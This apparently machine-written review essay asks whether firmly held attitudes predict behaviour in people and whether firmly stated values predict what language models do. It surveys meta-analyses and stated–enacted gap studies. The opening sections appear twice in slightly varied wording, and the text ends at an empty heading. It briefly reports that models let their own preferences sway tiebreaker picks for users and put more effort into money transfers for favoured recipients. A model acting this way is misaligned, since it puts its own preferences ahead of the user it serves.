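# Attitude strength in language models: do firmly stated values guide what a model does?

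## What makes an attitude strong in people, and why strength predicts behaviour

In social psychology, attitude strength means how durable an attitude is and how much it affects thought and behaviour, regardless of whether the attitude is favourable or unfavourable. Two people may both favour a carbon tax, but one drops the opinion after a single conversation while the other campaigns for the tax for years. Psychologists have found that strong attitudes predict behaviour better than weak ones.

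Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also answer questions about what is good and what matters, and companies now use them to carry out tasks as well as to talk. It is an open question whether a model's answers in favour of honesty or privacy predict its actions better when they are firm, by some measure, than when they are shaky, as strong attitudes do in people. The prediction that they should, along with most of the candidate measures of firmness, comes from research on people.

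An attitude is an overall evaluation of something, such as a politician, a brand of coffee or a tax, as good or bad. A value is a broad goal or principle, such as honesty or privacy, that a person treats as important across many situations. One value can underlie many attitudes. For example, someone who values privacy will probably dislike facial recognition in shops and may also resent a neighbour's camera.

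In 1995, the psychologists Jon Krosnick and Richard Petty gave a widely accepted definition of attitude strength as the extent to which attitudes show "the qualities of durability and impactfulness" (quoted in Miller and Peterson, 2004). By this definition, a strong attitude lasts over time, resists change when someone attacks it, shapes how its holder takes in information, and guides behaviour.

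Because guiding behaviour is itself a mark of a strong attitude, the claim that strong attitudes guide behaviour is true by definition. Researchers can test it only by measuring another attribute of the attitude beforehand, such as how sure its holder is, and then checking whether attitudes with more of that attribute predict later behaviour better. An attribute that does this is called a moderator, a variable that makes the link between two others stronger or weaker. Psychologists have tested many attributes as moderators. Of these, accessibility and certainty bear most directly on language models.

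### Accessibility and certainty

Accessibility is how readily an attitude comes to mind when a person encounters its object. Fazio (2007), in *Attitudes as Object-Evaluation Associations of Varying Strength*, treats an attitude as a learned link in memory between an object and an evaluation of it. When the link is weak, a person who encounters the object has to work out what they think of it, but a strong enough link brings the evaluation to mind automatically.

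Researchers measure the strength of the link by asking people whether a thing is good or bad and timing the answer, on the assumption that a strong link produces a quick response. Early laboratory work supported that assumption. Fazio reports that people who had completed a single attitude measure about each of several new objects, and so had pulled together what they knew about them, later answered questions about those objects faster.

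There are two reasons to expect an accessible attitude to influence behaviour. The person can use it when making a decision, whereas an attitude that does not come to mind cannot affect the choice. It also shapes what the person perceives, so someone whose hostility towards a group is easily activated may mistake a tool in a group member's hand for a weapon. Both effects occur at the moment of action, and neither requires the person to have an opinion about how strong the attitude is.

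Certainty, which some researchers call confidence, is a person's sense of how sure they are of an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by asking. The question is ambiguous, because people can be sure what their attitude is, which psychologists call clarity, or sure that it is right, which they call correctness. A juror may know that she leans towards acquittal and still doubt that acquittal is the right verdict. Expressing an attitude repeatedly raises clarity but not correctness, while learning that other people agree does more to raise correctness.

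*Values and attitude certainty* (2022) reports three experiments that separated clarity from correctness in the case of values. In the first, 190 undergraduates read an editorial against civil rights policies and wrote down their thoughts. A computer then gave some students a score of 2 out of 10 and others 9 out of 10, supposedly for how far their thoughts rested on their important values, but the scores were invented. Students who received the high score rated the clarity of their attitude at 6.36 on a nine-point scale, against 5.57 for those with the low score and 5.59 for a group that got no score. Attitudes towards the policies did not differ between the groups. Ratings of correctness were also higher with the high score than with the low one, at 5.57 against 5.18, but that difference could easily be chance. The effect on clarity remained after controlling statistically for correctness,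 so the two kinds of certainty differ in degree.

In the experiment, a remark about the source of people's opinions changed how sure they felt but not the opinions themselves. A report of certainty is therefore partly a report about oneself, and false information can change it. In the later experiments, the increase in clarity came with stronger intentions to act on the attitude. But intending to act is easier than acting, and the best evidence on behaviour comes from other studies.

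### What raises the link with later behaviour

*Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior* (Glasman and Albarracín, 2006) is a meta-analysis of many studies in which participants encountered something new to them, such as a type of puzzle or a proposal to introduce comprehensive exams at their university, reported their attitude to it, and then had a chance to act. It excludes studies that measured only intentions and did not observe behaviour.

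The restriction to new objects deals with a problem in older reviews, because people have no history with, say, a puzzle they have never seen. With a familiar brand or politician, a person's past behaviour may have produced both an attitude that comes to mind quickly and the later act, in which case the attitude would not have caused the act. Likewise, people may feel confident because they have never changed their minds, in which case confidence would be a by-product of stability and have no effect of its own.

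The search yielded 29 reports with 128 experimental conditions and 4,598 participants. The average correlation between attitude and later behaviour was .52, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A 1995 meta-analysis by Stephen Kraus found an average of .38, but it included studies that matched attitude and behaviour poorly, for instance by predicting church attendance from attitudes to religion in general. When the measures were well matched, Kraus's average was also close to .52.

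Glasman and Albarracín then used two analyses to find what made the correlation larger or smaller. The first compared study conditions that ranked low on a factor with conditions that ranked high on it. The second tested whether, among the conditions within each report, the attitude–behaviour correlation rose with the factor. The last column of the table gives the results of the second analysis. Each value there is a correlation between a factor and the size of the attitude–behaviour correlation, so .40 does not mean that attitudes predicted behaviour at .40.

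| Factor | Attitude–behaviour correlation, factor low | Same, factor high | Association with that correlation inside reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the attitude between two reports | .53 | .59 | .66 |
| Accessibility (speed of answer) | .55 | .59 | .40 |
| Confidence | .52 | .59 | .44 |
| Reporting the attitude repeatedly rather than once | .48 | .59 | .24 |
| One-sided rather than two-sided information | .43 | .55 | .12 |
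| Match between public or private report and public or private act | .37 | .54 | .57 |
| Match between focus on feelings or reasons and the kind of act | .23 | .56 | .81 |

The classic strength attributes, in the first three rows, make less difference than one might expect. When the correlation rises from .52 to .59, the share of variation in behaviour that attitudes account for rises from about 27 to about 35 per cent, a useful but modest gain. In the comparison across studies, the effects of accessibility and confidence were not statistically significant.

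Part of the explanation is that laboratories timed different things. Average response times ranged from well under a second in some reports to about five seconds in others, so they can't be usefully compared across laboratories. Within reports, where one team used one procedure, accessibility and confidence both showed significant associations. For accessibility, the differences in timing seem a sound reason to trust the within-report result. The evidence for confidence is weaker, because its effect again fell short of significance when Glasman and Albarracín combined the more exact estimates available for a smaller set of studies. The effect of stability held up in both analyses.

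The biggest differences in the table come from how well the situation in which people report an attitude matches the situation in which they act. People who thought about their feelings towards a puzzle predicted well how much they would play with it for fun, but poorly how much they would use it to practise for a test. People who stated an opinion in private could act differently in front of an audience. To show that strength matters, researchers have to hold this match constant. Otherwise, when people's actions differ from their answers because they were asked the wrong question, their attitudes will look weak.

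Researchers have long expected direct experience with an object to make attitudes better predictors of behaviour. However, attitudes that people formed by trying the object out predicted behaviour worse (.41) than attitudes formed without that experience (.52). Trying something out often leaves mixed impressions, and once Glasman and Albarracín controlled for other factors, including the one-sidedness of the information and its relevance to the later act, experience had a positive effect.

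They also tested which factors worked through others. Reporting an attitude repeatedly and having direct experience made it come to mind faster, which strengthened its link with behaviour. Confidence, one-sided information and information relevant to the act made people more likely to hold the same attitude when the time came to act. Once this stability was accounted for, confidence had no detectable effect of its own. On this account, people who feel sure act on their attitudes mainly because they are less likely to reconsider them in the meantime.

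Accessibility and stability were almost uncorrelated within reports (a correlation of .06). Glasman and Albarracín take this to mean that an attitude can influence behaviour in two ways. A person can retrieve it from memory, or rebuild it on the spot from the same information and reach the same attitude. The second way matters for later arguments about language models, because it allows consistent answers without a stored attitude.

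When people cared little or only moderately about the issue, the attitude–behaviour correlation was .25 if the initial attitude had little relevance to the act, and .45 to .47 if it had a lot. When people cared a great deal, relevance hardly mattered, and the correlations were .57 and .59. Presumably these people had already thought, unprompted, about how they would act. The statistical support for this interaction between motivation and relevance is marginal.

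These findings have limits, most of which Glasman and Albarracín concede. Nearly all the studies took place in laboratories with college students. In 44 per cent of conditions, participants acted straight after reporting their attitude, and in the rest the gap ran from about fifteen minutes to two weeks. Participants were free to act as they pleased, which people seldom are outside the laboratory. The stability results rest on 19 conditions and the accessibility results on 43, and Glasman and Albarracín describe the statistical method they used to test the routes as the less conservative choice. The general claim that some attributes of an attitude strengthen its link with behaviour seems broadly safe to me, if it means modest and uneven gains.

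## What makes an attitude strong in people, and why strength predicts behaviour

In social psychology, attitude strength is how durable an attitude is and how much it affects thought and behaviour. It is separate from the attitude's direction, so two people may both favour a carbon tax, yet one drops the opinion after a single conversation while the other campaigns on it for years. Psychologists have found that strong attitudes predict behaviour better than weak ones.

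Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also answer questions about what is good and what matters, and companies now use them to carry out tasks as well as to talk. It is an open question whether a model's answers in favour of honesty or privacy predict its actions better when they are firm, by some measure, than when they are shaky. The prediction that they should comes from research on people, as do most of the candidate measures of firmness.

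An attitude is an overall evaluation of something, such as a politician or a tax, as good or bad. A value is a broad goal or principle, such as honesty or privacy, that a person treats as important across many situations. One value can shape many attitudes. For example, someone who cares about privacy will probably dislike facial recognition in shops and may resent a neighbour's camera.

In their widely accepted 1995 definition, the psychologists Jon Krosnick and Richard Petty describe attitude strength as the extent to which attitudes show "the qualities of durability and impactfulness" (quoted in Miller and Peterson, 2004). A strong attitude lasts over time, resists change when attacked, shapes how its holder takes in information, and guides behaviour.

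Strong attitudes are defined partly by their effect on behaviour, so the claim that they guide behaviour is true by definition. To make the claim testable, researchers have to measure something else about the attitude beforehand, such as how sure its holder is, and then check whether attitudes that score higher on that measure are better guides to later behaviour. A variable that makes the link between two others stronger or weaker is called a moderator. Psychologists have tested many attributes as moderators, including accessibility and certainty.

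### Accessibility and certainty

Accessibility is how readily an attitude comes to mind when its object appears. Fazio (2007), in *Attitudes as Object-Evaluation Associations of Varying Strength*, treats an attitude as a learned link in memory between an object and an evaluation of it. If the link is weak, a person who encounters the object has to work out what they think of it, but if it is strong enough, the evaluation comes to mind automatically.

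Researchers gauge the strength of the link by timing how quickly people say whether a thing is good or bad, on the assumption that a strong link gives a quick response. Early laboratory work supported that assumption. Fazio reports that people who had completed a single attitude measure about each of several new objects, and so had pulled together what they knew of them, later answered questions about those objects faster.

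We can expect an accessible attitude to affect behaviour for two reasons. First, a person can base a decision on an attitude only if it comes to mind at the time, and an accessible attitude comes to mind easily. Second, the attitude affects how the person sees the situation. For example, someone whose hostility towards a group is easily activated may mistake a tool in a group member's hand for a weapon. Both effects can occur even if the person has no opinion about how strong the attitude is.

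Certainty, which some researchers call confidence, is a person's sense of how sure they are of an attitude. Researchers usually measure it by asking, but the question is ambiguous. People can be sure what their attitude is, which psychologists call clarity, or sure that the attitude is right, which they call correctness. A juror may know that she leans towards acquittal and still doubt that acquittal is the right verdict. Repeatedly expressing an attitude raises clarity but does not change correctness, while learning that other people agree raises correctness more than clarity.

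Three experiments in *Values and attitude certainty* (2022) tested which kind of certainty grows when people believe that an attitude rests on their values. In the first, 190 undergraduates read an editorial against civil rights policies and wrote down their thoughts. Some then received a made-up computer score for how far those thoughts rested on their important values, either 2 or 9 out of 10. Students with the high score rated the clarity of their attitude at 6.36 on a nine-point scale, against 5.57 for those with the low score and 5.59 for those with no score. Their attitudes towards the policies did not differ. Ratings of correctness were also higher with the high score than with the low one (5.57 against 5.18), but they did not differ significantly across the three groups, and the effect on clarity remained after controlling for correctness.

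So a false remark about where people's opinions came from changed how sure they felt without changing the opinions. A report of certainty is partly a report about oneself. In the third experiment, the gain in clarity was accompanied by stronger intentions to act on the attitude. However, intending to act is easier than acting, and the evidence on behaviour comes from other studies.

### What raises the link with later behaviour

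*Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior* (Glasman and Albarracín, 2006) is a meta-analysis of studies in which participants encountered something new to them, such as a type of puzzle or a proposal to introduce comprehensive exams at their university, reported their attitude to it, and then had a chance to act. It excluded studies that recorded only intentions.

The restriction to new objects deals with a problem in older reviews, because people have no history with something they have never seen, such as a new puzzle. With a familiar brand or politician, a person's past behaviour may have produced both an attitude that comes to mind quickly and the later act, and the attitude would then not have caused the act. Likewise, people may feel confident because they have never changed their mind, so their confidence would be a result of stability and have no effect of its own.

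The search yielded 29 reports with 128 experimental conditions and 4,598 participants. The average correlation between attitude and later behaviour was .52, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A 1995 meta-analysis by Kraus found an average of .38, but it included studies whose measures of attitude and behaviour matched poorly, such as those that predicted church attendance from attitudes to religion in general. For well-matched measures, Kraus's average was very close to .52.

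Glasman and Albarracín then used two methods to test what made the correlation larger or smaller. They compared studies that ranked low on a factor with studies that ranked high, and they tested whether the attitude–behaviour correlation rose with the factor across the conditions within each report. The last column of the table gives the results of the second analysis. Each value is the correlation between a factor and the size of the attitude–behaviour correlation, so .40 there does not mean that attitudes predicted behaviour at .40.

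| Factor | Attitude–behaviour correlation, factor low | Same, factor high | Association with that correlation inside reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the attitude between two reports | .53 | .59 | .66 |
| Accessibility (speed of answer) | .55 | .59 | .40 |
| Confidence | .52 | .59 | .44 |
| Reporting the attitude repeatedly, not once | .48 | .59 | .24 |
| One-sided information, not two-sided | .43 | .55 | .12 |
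| Match between public or private report and public or private act | .37 | .54 | .57 |
| Match between focus on feelings or reasons and the kind of act | .23 | .56 | .81 |

The classic strength attributes, in the first three rows, make less difference than one might expect. Raising the correlation from .52 to .59 increases the share of variation in behaviour that attitudes account for from about 27 to about 35 per cent, a useful but modest gain. In the comparison across studies, the effects of accessibility and confidence were not statistically significant.

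Measurement is part of the explanation. Average response times ranged from well under a second in some reports to about five seconds in others, so speeds can hardly be compared across laboratories. Within reports, where procedures were more alike, accessibility and confidence both showed significant associations. The within-report result for accessibility therefore seems trustworthy. The result for confidence is less certain, because its effect was not significant when Glasman and Albarracín combined the more exact estimates that some studies allowed. Stability had the most consistent results across the two kinds of comparison.

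The biggest differences in the table come from how well the situation in which people report an attitude matches the one in which they act. If people focus on their feelings about a puzzle, their attitude predicts fairly well whether they will play with it for fun, but poorly whether they will use it to practise for a test. Someone may also not stand by a private opinion in front of others. Anyone who wants to show that strength matters has to hold this match constant. Otherwise, an attitude will look weak when the real problem is that people were asked the wrong question.

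Attitudes that people formed by trying the object out predicted behaviour less well (.41) than attitudes formed without that experience (.52). This was surprising because researchers had long emphasised direct experience. But trying something out often leaves mixed impressions, and once Glasman and Albarracín controlled for how one-sided the information was and how relevant it was to the later behaviour, direct experience had a positive effect.

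They also tested how each factor worked. Reporting an attitude repeatedly and having direct experience made the attitude come to mind faster, which strengthened its link with behaviour. Confidence, one-sided information and information relevant to the act made the attitude more stable, so the person was more likely to still hold it when the time came to act. After they accounted for stability, confidence had no detectable effect of its own. On this account, people who feel sure act on their attitudes mainly because they are less inclined to reconsider them in the meantime.

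Accessibility and stability were almost uncorrelated within reports (r = .06). Glasman and Albarracín take this to mean that an attitude can guide behaviour in two ways. A person can retrieve it from memory or rebuild the same attitude on the spot from the same information.

Motivation mattered as well. When people cared little or only moderately about the issue, the attitude–behaviour correlation was .25 if the initial attitude had little relevance to the act and .45 to .47 if it was highly relevant. When people cared a great deal, relevance hardly made a difference (.57 and .59), presumably because they had already considered how they would act without being prompted. The statistical support for this interaction between motivation and relevance is marginal.

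Nearly all the studies took place in laboratories with college students. In 44 per cent of conditions, participants acted immediately after reporting their attitude, and in the rest the gap ran from about fifteen minutes to two weeks. Participants were free to act as they pleased, which is seldom true outside the laboratory. The stability results rest on 19 conditions and the accessibility results on 43, and Glasman and Albarracín urge caution about the tests of the routes. Given these limits, the results support only a claim of modest and uneven gains.

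### Three complications

Psychologists argued for years over whether certainty, accessibility, importance, knowledge and the other features of strong attitudes rise and fall together as a single quantity. Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008) reviewed the dispute and firmly concluded that they are separate facets. On that view, "attitude strength" is an umbrella term for a family of outcomes with different causes. The near-zero correlation between accessibility and stability fits this view, as does the split within certainty between clarity and correctness. An attitude can therefore be strong in one respect and weak in another. For example, a person may answer a question about nuclear power instantly, then give a different answer just as quickly a month later. Similarly, evidence that one strength measure for language models (any quantity proposed as a model's counterpart of attitude strength) predicts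 action is not evidence that the others do.

The second complication is that certainty can make some attitudes easier to change. In *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty*, Clarkson, Tormala and Rucker (2008) contrasted two hypotheses. The traditional one, which they called the crystallization hypothesis, is that certainty hardens any attitude. The amplification hypothesis is that certainty magnifies whatever effect the attitude already tends to have. Suppose one person sees only good in wind farms and another likes the clean power but hates the look of them. Under crystallization, making either person surer of their attitude should make them harder to persuade. Amplification predicts this only for the enthusiast, because the other person becomes surer of having mixed feelings. Clarkson and colleagues raised or lowered certainty in three experiments. More certainty increased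 resistance to persuasion when attitudes were one-sided and decreased it when they were ambivalent, as amplification predicts.

A measure of certainty is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of conflict. This matters especially for values, because the interesting decisions tend to be those in which two values, such as privacy and safety, conflict.

*A Network Perspective on Attitude Strength* (Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues, 2017) describes an attitude as a network of beliefs, feelings and behaviours towards an object, linked wherever one influences another, and proposes that stronger attitudes have denser networks. In its example, two voters, Alice and Bob, both judge Donald Trump charismatic, honest and competent, but only Alice's judgments depend closely on one another. If they learn of a mistake that casts doubt on Trump's competence, Bob can revise that judgment alone. Alice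 has to revise her other judgments too or dismiss the news, and the denser her network, the more likely she is to dismiss it. Because behaviour is part of the network, density should also tie her vote more closely to her opinions.

They tested this on American election surveys from 1980 to 2012, with 18,795 participants. For each candidate in each election, they divided voters into three groups by interest in the campaign and estimated a network for each group, 54 in all. They measured density by the average shortest path between nodes, which is smaller in denser networks. The average fell from 2.44 in the least interested groups to 1.80 in the most interested. Longer paths went with a weaker link between a group's pre-election rating of the candidate and its vote (r = −.71), and with ratings that were less stable after the election (r = −.66).

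These correlations are large, but they describe groups, and Dalege and colleagues acknowledge that the step from groups to individuals is not straightforward. Interested voters also differ from uninterested ones in many ways besides network density, so the data cannot establish that density is the cause. Unlike a simple notion of hardness, the account does explain how a firm attitude can change abruptly. Dense networks should change in an all-or-nothing way, holding firm for long stretches and becoming unstable when they have to fit in a lot of conflicting information at once.

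### Terms for language models

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set the parameters by training the network to predict how text continues. It handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text the network computes a score for every token that could come next, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

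p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, p(i) is its probability, and the sum runs over all tokens. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

T is the sampling temperature, which the user or developer chooses. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the network gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 0. The probability of A is about .88 at a temperature of 1, .98 at 0.5 and .73 at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the software picks A almost every time. Ten identical answers may therefore reflect a lopsided preference or just a low temperature.

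A model's context is the text it is given on a particular occasion, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. Changing the context can change the answer without changing the model's parameters. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples. It alters the parameters, so its effects carry over into every later conversation. Developers use it to turn a general predictor of text into an assistant with particular manners and values.

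Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes in turning the context into token probabilities. The network computes new ones for each context. Researchers can record them while a model answers, or add to or subtract from them partway through the computation and see how the answer changes.

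## The gap between stated and enacted values in language models, and the prediction about strength

To compare a language model's stated and enacted values, researchers usually measure each in a separate conversation. They get the stated value by asking the model directly what it values, and infer the enacted value from what it chooses or does in a concrete situation. The mismatch between the two is the stated–enacted gap, which some papers call the value–action gap or the stated–revealed preference gap.

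### How a study obtains the two values

The simplest way to elicit a stated value is a questionnaire. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which respondents rate how closely they resemble a person in a short description. Another method is to ask a model to compare two values in the abstract, for instance whether truthfulness matters more than privacy. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) ranks 16 values this way. A model can rate every value highly on a questionnaire, while forced comparisons produce a ranking even where the model has no preference.

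Researchers mostly measure enacted values with scenarios. Huang and colleagues turned 3,000 Reddit posts from people seeking advice into 15,000 questions, each with four possible actions that express different values, and counted how often a model picked the action for each value. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026), models instead wrote advice in their own words, and a second model labeled the values the advice supported. Writing advice is closer to what chatbots do in practice, but the second model's labels agreed only moderately with human annotators' labels (a kappa of about .62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

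A language model's output is always text, but it counts as an action when it has a consequence, as when a command sends an email or edits a file. In most of this literature, the model only picks an option in a story about someone else, so its choice has no consequence. This design is practical because multiple-choice questions are inexpensive, safe and easy to score by the thousand, and because a value such as loyalty seldom affects what a model does in the office and coding tasks that companies give it. But the results then measure how well a model's stated values agree with its answers about stories, rather than with its actions.

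A few studies measure something closer to conduct. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models produce better work when it serves an outcome they prefer. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries, and fitted a ranking to each model's choices. The rankings predicted choices left out of the fitting with 94.4 per cent accuracy. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won. Other models, judging blind, preferred the piece written for the highly ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. Work written under a plain instruction to make an effort won 76.8 per cent of comparisons, so the models could produce better work and the judges could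 recognise it.

That result shows that a preferred outcome did not work as a reward. It is weaker evidence about whether models act on values when the task itself involves those values, since a person who cares about animals may write equally good essays for any sponsor. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper that Zhou and Ackerman cite, found that preferences showed up in donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

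*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preferences influenced their behaviour when the user did not want them to. The models rated leisure activities and, in a separate context, were asked to pick at random between two activities for a user who needed a tiebreaker. For GPT, Gemini and some Claude models, the picks correlated with the ratings. In an exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

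### Two measurements of the gap

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) introduces a test called ValueActionLens. It combines 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health and religion, to make 132 scenarios, and pairs each scenario with each of 56 values from a standard psychological list. For each pair, a language model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it, for a total of 14,784 actions. People from the relevant cultures checked a sample of 90 and judged 88 per cent of the actions correct.

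Seven models then did two tasks independently. In one they rated their agreement with each value in each scenario, and in the other they chose between the two actions. Shen and colleagues averaged over eight versions of each prompt, reduced every result to "agree" or "disagree", and scored the match with a statistic called F1:

F1 = 2·DD / (2·DD + M)

DD is the number of cases in which both tasks gave "disagree", and M is the number in which they gave different results. A score of 1 means a perfect match. GPT-4o-mini had the highest overall score, 0.564, and GPT-3.5-turbo had the lowest, 0.179. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.67 in American scenarios and 0.47 in Philippine ones.

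These scores make the gap look larger than it is. F1 ignores cases in which both tasks gave "agree", and between 70 and 80 per cent of responses were "agree". Shen and colleagues point out that random answers would score about 0.3 on such lopsided data. The two tasks gave different answers in only 14 to 19 per cent of the 7,392 cases for each model. If three-quarters of the answers to each task were "agree" and the tasks were unrelated, the answers would differ in 37.5 per cent of cases. So the models' statements do help predict their choices.

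GPT-3.5-turbo's mismatches were also almost all in the same direction. In 1,385 of 1,421, it rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it. A general tendency to choose such actions, whatever the model had said, would produce this pattern.

Some mismatches may come from the wording of the actions. In a scenario about work in India, a model disagreed with the value "Social Power" and then chose an action that began "I make decisions for my team, delegate tasks effectively". Shen and colleagues count this as a gap, but the action also describes a manager's ordinary job. In studies of people, attitudes predicted behaviour poorly when the question did not match the act, and the same problem would lower these scores.

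*Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) criticizes ValueActionLens for lacking a human comparison. Huang and colleagues included one in their own test. Across ten values, the correlation between questionnaire scores and scenario choices averaged .32 for the models and .41 for 47 people. By this measure, the gap between stated and enacted values is only a little wider in the models than in people, although the people's choices were also hypothetical.

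Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, measured the gap as a change in probability. They wrote 23 general questions, each setting two principles against each other, and ten paraphrases of each. The share of paraphrases on which a model sided with a principle gave its stated probability. The enacted probability came from forced choices in concrete scenarios, each in a fresh conversation so that the earlier answer could not influence the later one. The deviation is the distance between the two:

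D = |Pr(A given context) − Pr(A)|

A is the principle that the model favours in general. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to about 84 per cent of the general questions, and Gu and colleagues left it out of the comparison. In one case, GPT agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and had a self-driving car swerve into one person to spare five. It chose not to swerve when doing so would kill two people. Gu and colleagues correctly class this as a departure from the utilitarian principle, though the original question did not mention two deaths.

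Because D is a distance, a firm answer can score worse than a shaky one. Suppose one model sides with a principle in six paraphrases out of ten and follows it in half the scenarios, so D is 0.1. Another sides with it every time and follows it in seven scenarios out of ten, so D is 0.3, although it acts on the principle more often. One case in their data, though, counts directly against the idea that firmly stated values guide behavior. On one question about risk, GPT's deviation was 1.000, the maximum, which is possible only if it gave the same answer to every paraphrase and went against that answer in every scenario.

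### The prediction as a formula

Neither study asks whether the gap narrows as stated values become firmer. Strength is the proposed moderator here, and the claim takes the form of an equation:

enacted = b0 + b1·stated + b2·strength + b3·(stated × strength)

Suppose that stated and enacted values run from −1 (against the value) to +1 (for it), and that a strength measure runs from 0 to 1. The terms then mean the following:

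- b0 is the baseline, the enacted value to expect when the stated value and the strength are both zero. A general leaning towards actions that sound good, as GPT-3.5-turbo may have, would appear here.
- b1 is how far the enacted value rises with the stated value when strength is zero.
- b2 is how far strength shifts the enacted value when the stated value is neutral. Strength has no direction, so there is little reason to expect much of an effect.
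- b3 is how much more closely the enacted value follows the stated one as strength increases. The prediction is that b3 is above zero.

The slope on the stated value is b1 + b3·strength. If b1 is 0.2 and b3 is 0.5, the slope is 0.25 at a strength of 0.1 and 0.65 at a strength of 0.9. If b3 is zero, a firm statement is no better a guide to what the model does than a weak one, and if b3 is negative, it is a worse guide.

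The average gap between stated and enacted values cannot by itself confirm or refute the prediction about strength. A numerical test needs the stated value, the enacted value and a measure of strength for the same cases. Strength must also be measured by something other than how extreme the stated rating is. Otherwise, the test would only detect a nonlinear relation between stated and enacted values.

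Real data also contain error, which the equation leaves out. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' preferences in dedicated tests with how they play three social dilemmas. The models appeared more concerned about others and the environment in the tests than in their play. Models with similar priorities can act differently because they differ in planning and in how consistently they choose. Poor planning can therefore produce a gap even where the value is firm.

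### What could stand in for strength

Besides accessibility, certainty and ambivalence, psychologists study importance and moral conviction as attributes of attitude strength. *Network Structure Explains the Impact of Attitudes on Voting Decisions* (2017) lists importance among the most widely researched attributes, and *From traces to measures* (2024) defines moral conviction as the degree to which an attitude is tied to deeper moral values. Most strength attributes have a proposed counterpart in models.

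Even answer stability, the most familiar counterpart, depends on what the researcher varies. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) compared answers across paraphrases, related questions, question formats and translations, and found models relatively consistent. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) reports that models contradict their own earlier moral judgments when only the framing of the question changes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) measures certainty as the entropy of a model's answers to six repeated queries per scenario, which runs from 0, when every answer is the same, to the logarithm of the number of possible actions.

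| Human attribute | Proposed machine counterpart | How researchers measure it | Where the analogy is loosest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability over time | Answer stability | Change the wording, option order or preceding conversation and compare answers | A person's attitude lasts through weeks of new experience, while a model's parameters stay fixed between conversations |
| Certainty | Answer entropy | Token probabilities, or the spread of repeated answers | Certainty is a person's judgment about their own attitude; entropy also reflects wording and sampling temperature |
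| Accessibility | Unprompted mention | Count how often a value comes up when the prompt does not name it | Psychologists time responses, and a model's speed has no comparable meaning |
| Resistance to persuasion | Resistance | Argue against the stated position and see whether it changes | A model may give way because training rewarded agreeing with users |
| Durability | Persistence | Fine-tune on other data, then test the value again | Training changes the parameters directly, and nobody weighs a reason |
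| Link in memory between object and evaluation | Value direction | Read or shift activations along the direction | The direction may track talk about a value, not commitment to it |
| Importance and moral conviction | Self-report | Ask the model how much a value matters to it | The same kind of answer supplies both the value and its strength |
| Ambivalence | Rate of neutral answers | Offer "equal" or "depends" as options | Neutrality may come from training in caution |

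### Three levels of comparison

The equation does not specify what a case is. It could be a model, a value or a context.

One test is whether models with firmer stated values have narrower gaps. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 models, correlating each model's stated ranking of 16 values with the ranking derived from its answers to 3,000 dilemmas. More capable models had higher correlations (ρ = .58 across 16 models) when neutral answers were allowed in the abstract comparisons but not in the dilemmas. There was no such relation when both required a choice or both allowed neutral answers. Models also differ in size, developer and training, any of which might produce a relation between firmness and action. In Huang and colleagues' study, the scenario choices of ten models correlated at .99 to 1.00 with one another, which leaves almost no difference in enacted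 values for firmness to explain.

One way to test the prediction is to compare values within a single model, which should act more reliably on the values it states more firmly. Rakshit and colleagues came close to testing this. GPT-4o endorsed benevolence and self-direction very often, but its advice matched those endorsements hardly better than chance. The match was better for achievement and tradition, which it endorsed less uniformly. They conclude that alignment is "not simply driven by endorsement strength". But by any measure in the table, a model can endorse a value often without holding it firmly. Also, when a model endorses a value in nearly every scenario, its statements vary too little to predict in which scenarios its advice will support the value.

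The third option is to follow one value in one model across contexts, such as countries, personas or system prompts. In ValueActionLens, GPT-4o-mini's gap for "Choosing Own Goals" was the largest of all 56 values in the Philippine scenarios and small in the American ones. The prediction is that the model acts on the value most in the contexts where it states that value most firmly. This is the comparison that matters most to a company that has already chosen a model and wants to know how it will behave in a particular job.

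A pattern between models need not hold within each model. More capable models might be both firmer and more consistent, which would give a positive b3 between models even if, within each model, firmly stated values matched behaviour no better than the rest. To avoid this mistake, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, calculate correlations within each of 11 models, over about 54 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt. As a check, they also pool the data and separate the variation within models from the variation between them. When the questions and the task shared a conversation, the correlation between self-report and behaviour ranged from −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to +.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, a difference that an average over models would hide.

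## The case that values stated firmly are the ones acted on

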